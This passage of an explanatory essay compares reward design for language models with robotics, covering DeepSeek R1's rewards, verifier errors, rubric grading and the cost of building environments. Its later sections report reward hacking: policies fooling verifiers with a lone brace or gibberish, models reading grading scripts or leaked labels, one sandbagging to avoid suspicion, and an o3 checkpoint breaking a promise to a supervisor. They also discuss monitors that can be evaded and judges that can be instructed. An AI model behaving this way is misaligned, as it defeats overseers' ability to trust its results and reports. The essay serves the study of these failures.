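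The table also leaves out the cost of building a general reward model. RoboReward needed about 45,000 training examples. If a team spent $100,000 on building such a model and saved about $400 per task by not collecting comparisons, it would recover the money after roughly 240 tasks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues have released their models and data, so other teams can avoid most of this expense, but they still have to check the model on their own robot and task.

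## The same choice in training language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for robots, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics are one exactly known rule, which appends the token to the text. There are no motors to measure, and a failed attempt breaks nothing. If the difficulty of model-free learning comes from both the system and the reward, nearly all of it should come from the reward here.

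Planning is still hard when the dynamics are known exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and the append rule doesn't show which of them are correct or helpful. Models that work as agents also run programs, edit files and search the web, so the append rule doesn't describe all of their dynamics. Developers can usually copy and restart that software, which they can't do with a worn gripper.

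### Reward models and verifiers

One way to supply the reward is to learn it from preferences. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) gives OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the standard example. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate answers written by people, then fitted a reward model to human comparisons of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave the language model's answers. The fitting works as it does for robot clips, except that the reward model takes a question and an answer as input and usually outputs one number for the whole answer.

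The other way is to use a verifier. For a maths question with a known answer, a program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the reference. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which check that given inputs produce the right outputs. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, like the success signal for a robot arm, and it works for the same reason. Pretraining on large amounts of text means the model already succeeds some of the time.

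### DeepSeek's choice

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and learned from the differences in their rewards. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so a reward for correct answers alone gives it plenty to learn from.

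They avoided neural reward models in maths, coding and logic because, in their experience, such models are prone to reward hacking during large-scale training, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the whole process. They plot an example from a reward model for helpfulness, whose score kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests. This is good evidence that the helpfulness reward was unsafe to optimise for long, but weaker evidence about a reward model trained specifically to recognise correct maths.

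The rules left things out as well. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, because neither reward covered readability. The simulated robot that followed its speed commands by vibrating its legs had the same kind of problem. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a third hand-written term:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

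In a test on a smaller model, this term kept the language consistent and left maths performance about the same, but slightly reduced coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read.

R1 also had to write, edit and answer open questions. These tasks have no answer key, so DeepSeek did use learned rewards for them. It trained a safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preferences between paired answers came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winners and losers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers.

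The final stage of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps and used learned preference rewards only in the last 400, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, argues that this was feasible only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

Scores on two tests of general helpfulness rose in that final stage, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Both tests use a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce its training preferences, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this kind of judge scores highly. Votes by people on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, are more independent evidence. R1 shared first place there in January 2025 after an adjustment for style,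 but that ranking doesn't show how much the last 400 steps contributed.

### A right answer that scores zero

A rule can be wrong even when the question has only one answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give this example. The angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are acute, with $\sin\alpha = \sqrt5/5$ and $\sin(\alpha-\beta) = -\sqrt{10}/10$. What is $\beta$? The two sines imply $\cos\alpha = 2/\sqrt5$ and $\cos(\alpha-\beta) = 3/\sqrt{10}$, so

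$$\sin\beta = \sin\alpha\cos(\alpha-\beta) - \cos\alpha\sin(\alpha-\beta) = \frac{3}{\sqrt{50}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{50}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the reference answer is $\pi/4$ and the model answers 45°, which is the same angle, a verifier that compares strings will mark the answer wrong. A verifier that computes values makes the same mistake if it drops the degree sign and compares 45 with 0.785.

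Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this question. Two end in $\pi/4$, two end in 45°, and four are wrong. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to the first two and 0 to the other six, for an average of 0.25. DeepSeek's algorithm, which Huang and colleagues also used, subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each $\pi/4$ attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and every other attempt gets −0.58. Training therefore discourages a correct 45° as strongly as a wrong answer. If all four correct attempts had used degrees, all eight rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

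A verifier that rejected correct answers at random would do less damage. With 14% of them rejected, a correct answer would still earn 0.86 on average and a wrong one 0, so correct answers would still rank higher. Real rejections depend on how the answer is written. The model can adapt if the reference answers follow a convention, such as always using radians, but not if they are irregular. In another of the researchers' examples, the reference was $C_n^4$ and the verifier rejected $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, which is the same number written out.

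### Strict programs and gullible models

Huang and colleagues measured how often three widely used programs made this mistake on answers from a strong open model. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers that each program rejected:

| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
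|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The first four columns are sets of maths questions. The study's headline average of 14% matches that of Verl, the simplest program, which mostly compares strings. The other two can parse mathematical notation and average 7–8%. All three did badly on general science, where answers take more varied forms. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions that have more complicated answers.

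At least 98% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, so a policy has little to exploit. A language model can judge more flexibly whether two answers are equivalent, so Huang and colleagues combined the two methods. The program checks every answer first, and a model rechecks only the answers it rejects. With a small, off-the-shelf model, a policy trained on DeepScaleR averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, against 55.0 with the program alone. Training took about 26% longer.

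Tuning the small model to be a better verifier improved its performance on a fixed test but made it worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while the true success rate fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, which the tuned verifier accepted as correct.

The researchers tried 13 kinds of fake answer on many verifiers to see how common such weaknesses are. The table shows results for three models in the second-look role. A confident opening is a phrase that claims the answer is right but contains no answer.

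| Model taking the second look | Wrongly rejected answers it rescued | Fooled by an empty symbol | Fooled by a confident opening | Reward hacking in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model | 49% | 24% | 22% | None seen |
| Same model after tuning | 62% | 30% | 35% | Severe |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% | None seen |

The small general model was nearly as easy to fool as its tuned version, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a training run without exploits doesn't rule out that a stronger policy would find one.

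xVerify gives a verdict directly, whereas the other two write out their reasoning first. The researchers think the written reasoning gives a fake answer more to steer, and that training on plain verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. The explanation is plausible, but the models also differed in size and training data. Size alone was no protection. One kind of fake answer fooled a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in maths 38% of the time, while a general model of the same size was almost never fooled.

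The good set-up and the bad one scored almost the same on a fixed test. On DeepScaleR, the program and the untuned model together accepted 96.8% of correct answers, and 98.6% of the answers they accepted were correct. With the tuned model instead, the figures were 97.3% and 98.3%. In Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, reward models likewise ranked over 90% of new pairs correctly but still trained useless policies.

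### Written criteria, judged by a model

Many useful answers, such as a summary or a piece of advice, have no reference to match. A rubric is a compromise between a written and a learned reward: a person writes a list of criteria, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one. With $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$ and $c_i$ for the verdict, 1 or 0, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

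A summary of a contract might be scored on whether it names both parties (weight 2), gives the end date (3), stays under 150 words (1), and includes nothing the contract doesn't contain (4). A summary that invents a clause but meets the other criteria scores 0.6, and one that only omits the end date scores 0.7. The designer has to decide whether that order is right, as with the walking robot's 15 reward terms. The model that checks the summary may miss the invented clause, which is the kind of error learned rewards make. The word limit doesn't require a model because a program can count the words.

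DeepSeek used something close to a rubric to produce its helpfulness data. It instructed the judging model to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two candidate answers, and then consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise and whether anything was missing. The model then gave one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". The criteria had no separate scores or weights, so the model had to decide how much each one mattered.

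The clearest controlled result for scoring by parts comes from robotics. Reward Design Agent scored each subtask separately, and its humanoids followed instructions much better than Eureka's but succeeded no more often. Those scores only guided a search, though, and training a policy directly on a rubric puts more optimization pressure on the judge's scores.

### Building the tasks and graders

A verifier for maths looks almost free, but only because people have already solved the problems. DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning questions whose answers a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to judge, so the available verifier determined what the model practised. (Proofs written in a formal language are an exception, since a computer can check every step.)

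Programming tasks needed more work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems from two websites that don't publish their full tests, so it had a language model write programs to generate test inputs for each problem. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept those that caught known wrong solutions. Tests chosen this way are good at catching mistakes people have already made, but a policy under training can make other kinds. For bug fixes, DeepSeek used tests that came with real software projects.

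Once the model acts as an agent, a task also needs files, tools and a starting state, which developers together call an environment. Lambert estimates that current training uses around a million environments, and that the biggest runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Reinforcement learning now tends to take more computing than pretraining. One model, Beam, used 6,144 processors for under four weeks of pretraining and then 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which is at least 1.7 times as much processor time.

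Even if each environment took an engineer only one hour, a million of them would take 500 working years and cost $100 million at $100 an hour. Developers therefore have a strong reason to generate environments automatically or adapt existing material. This is harder in specialised fields. Physicists wrote the research tasks used to train BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), a model for scientific research.

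One person can write an answer-matching rule in an afternoon, and it covers thousands of questions. Most of the labour in reward design for language models goes into finding tasks where that rule grades correctly and building graders for tasks where no simple rule exists.

### Exploiting the tests

Imperfect graders lead to reward hacking even in the most advanced models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers have reported it in their own recent frontier models, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved.

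Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, collect several cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same tools. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 searched for the grading script and read it in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal such behaviour.

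One way to discourage cheating is to subtract reward whenever a second model, the monitor, detects it. Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach the policy to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves detected hacks unpenalised and confines what the policy learns from them to a separate set of weights, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented even hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, while the policy still learned the task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

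### What the reward teaches beyond the task

A policy that submits a brace has learned a trick that works on one verifier. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader is right, a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers want.

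Their test separates the two by changing what the model believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the study, describes the procedure:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and manuals, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
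3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The second authority is essential. If the documents covered only the grader's taste for a certain coding style, the model might infer that users like that style too and adopt it for their sake. With $R$ for how often the behaviour $f$ appears, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the developer, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

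A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to satisfy one particular authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority every time.

They then applied it to several stages of a training run for o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

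| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader in both cases. It had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The preference for the grader also grew over the run on neutral questions of coding style, by amounts that varied between tests. In a separate experiment, an open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards showed a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

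*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiers, and found no such effect. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the two runs differ in many ways, including the model and the training tasks, but it suggests that training with verifiers doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

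Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They want to use such measurements to test the arguments about why traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative. One of these arguments is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about the reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

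Suppose a training run has 10,000 rewarded attempts, spread evenly across its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but only once if there are 10,000. Working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every environment. Doing the task as intended can too, so variety alone doesn't favour following the grader over doing what the developer intended. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader is wrong. If graders err on 2% of tasks, following the grader earns slightly more reward, and a long run repeats that small advantage many times.

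This is a reason to fix rare errors in a verifier even when they barely affect its accuracy. But even a perfect verifier would reward both strategies equally, so training would not favor either one. The two could still lead to different behavior later, when the model believes that nobody is grading it.

### What carries over from robots

Researchers choose between hand-written and learned rewards in much the same way for language models as for robots. DeepSeek wrote the reward for correctness by hand and learned the one for helpfulness, as Escontrela and colleagues wrote the reward for following a speed command and learned the one for natural movement. In both fields, a success signal is enough once pretraining has produced a policy that sometimes succeeds. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the whole training sequence of language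 models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation.

Other lessons transfer less well. A program can check a maths answer against a key in milliseconds, while checking whether a robot has succeeded requires a sensor, a simulator or a person, and each physical trial takes time. Arithmetic also works the same in training and in use, so a model that learns to solve equations doesn't face a gap like the one between a simulated gripper and a real one, though an agent that learns in a sandboxed copy of an office's software does.

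A language model can also influence its judge more directly than a robot can. The gripper that hid an object from the camera could fool its human judges only by moving. A language model writes the text its judge reads, so it can include a confident claim of success or an instruction to the judge. A walking policy that receives joint angles and outputs motor commands also cannot represent who scores it, whereas a language model has learned about graders, tests and training from the text it was trained on. Robots that run on large pretrained models may eventually have this knowledge too.
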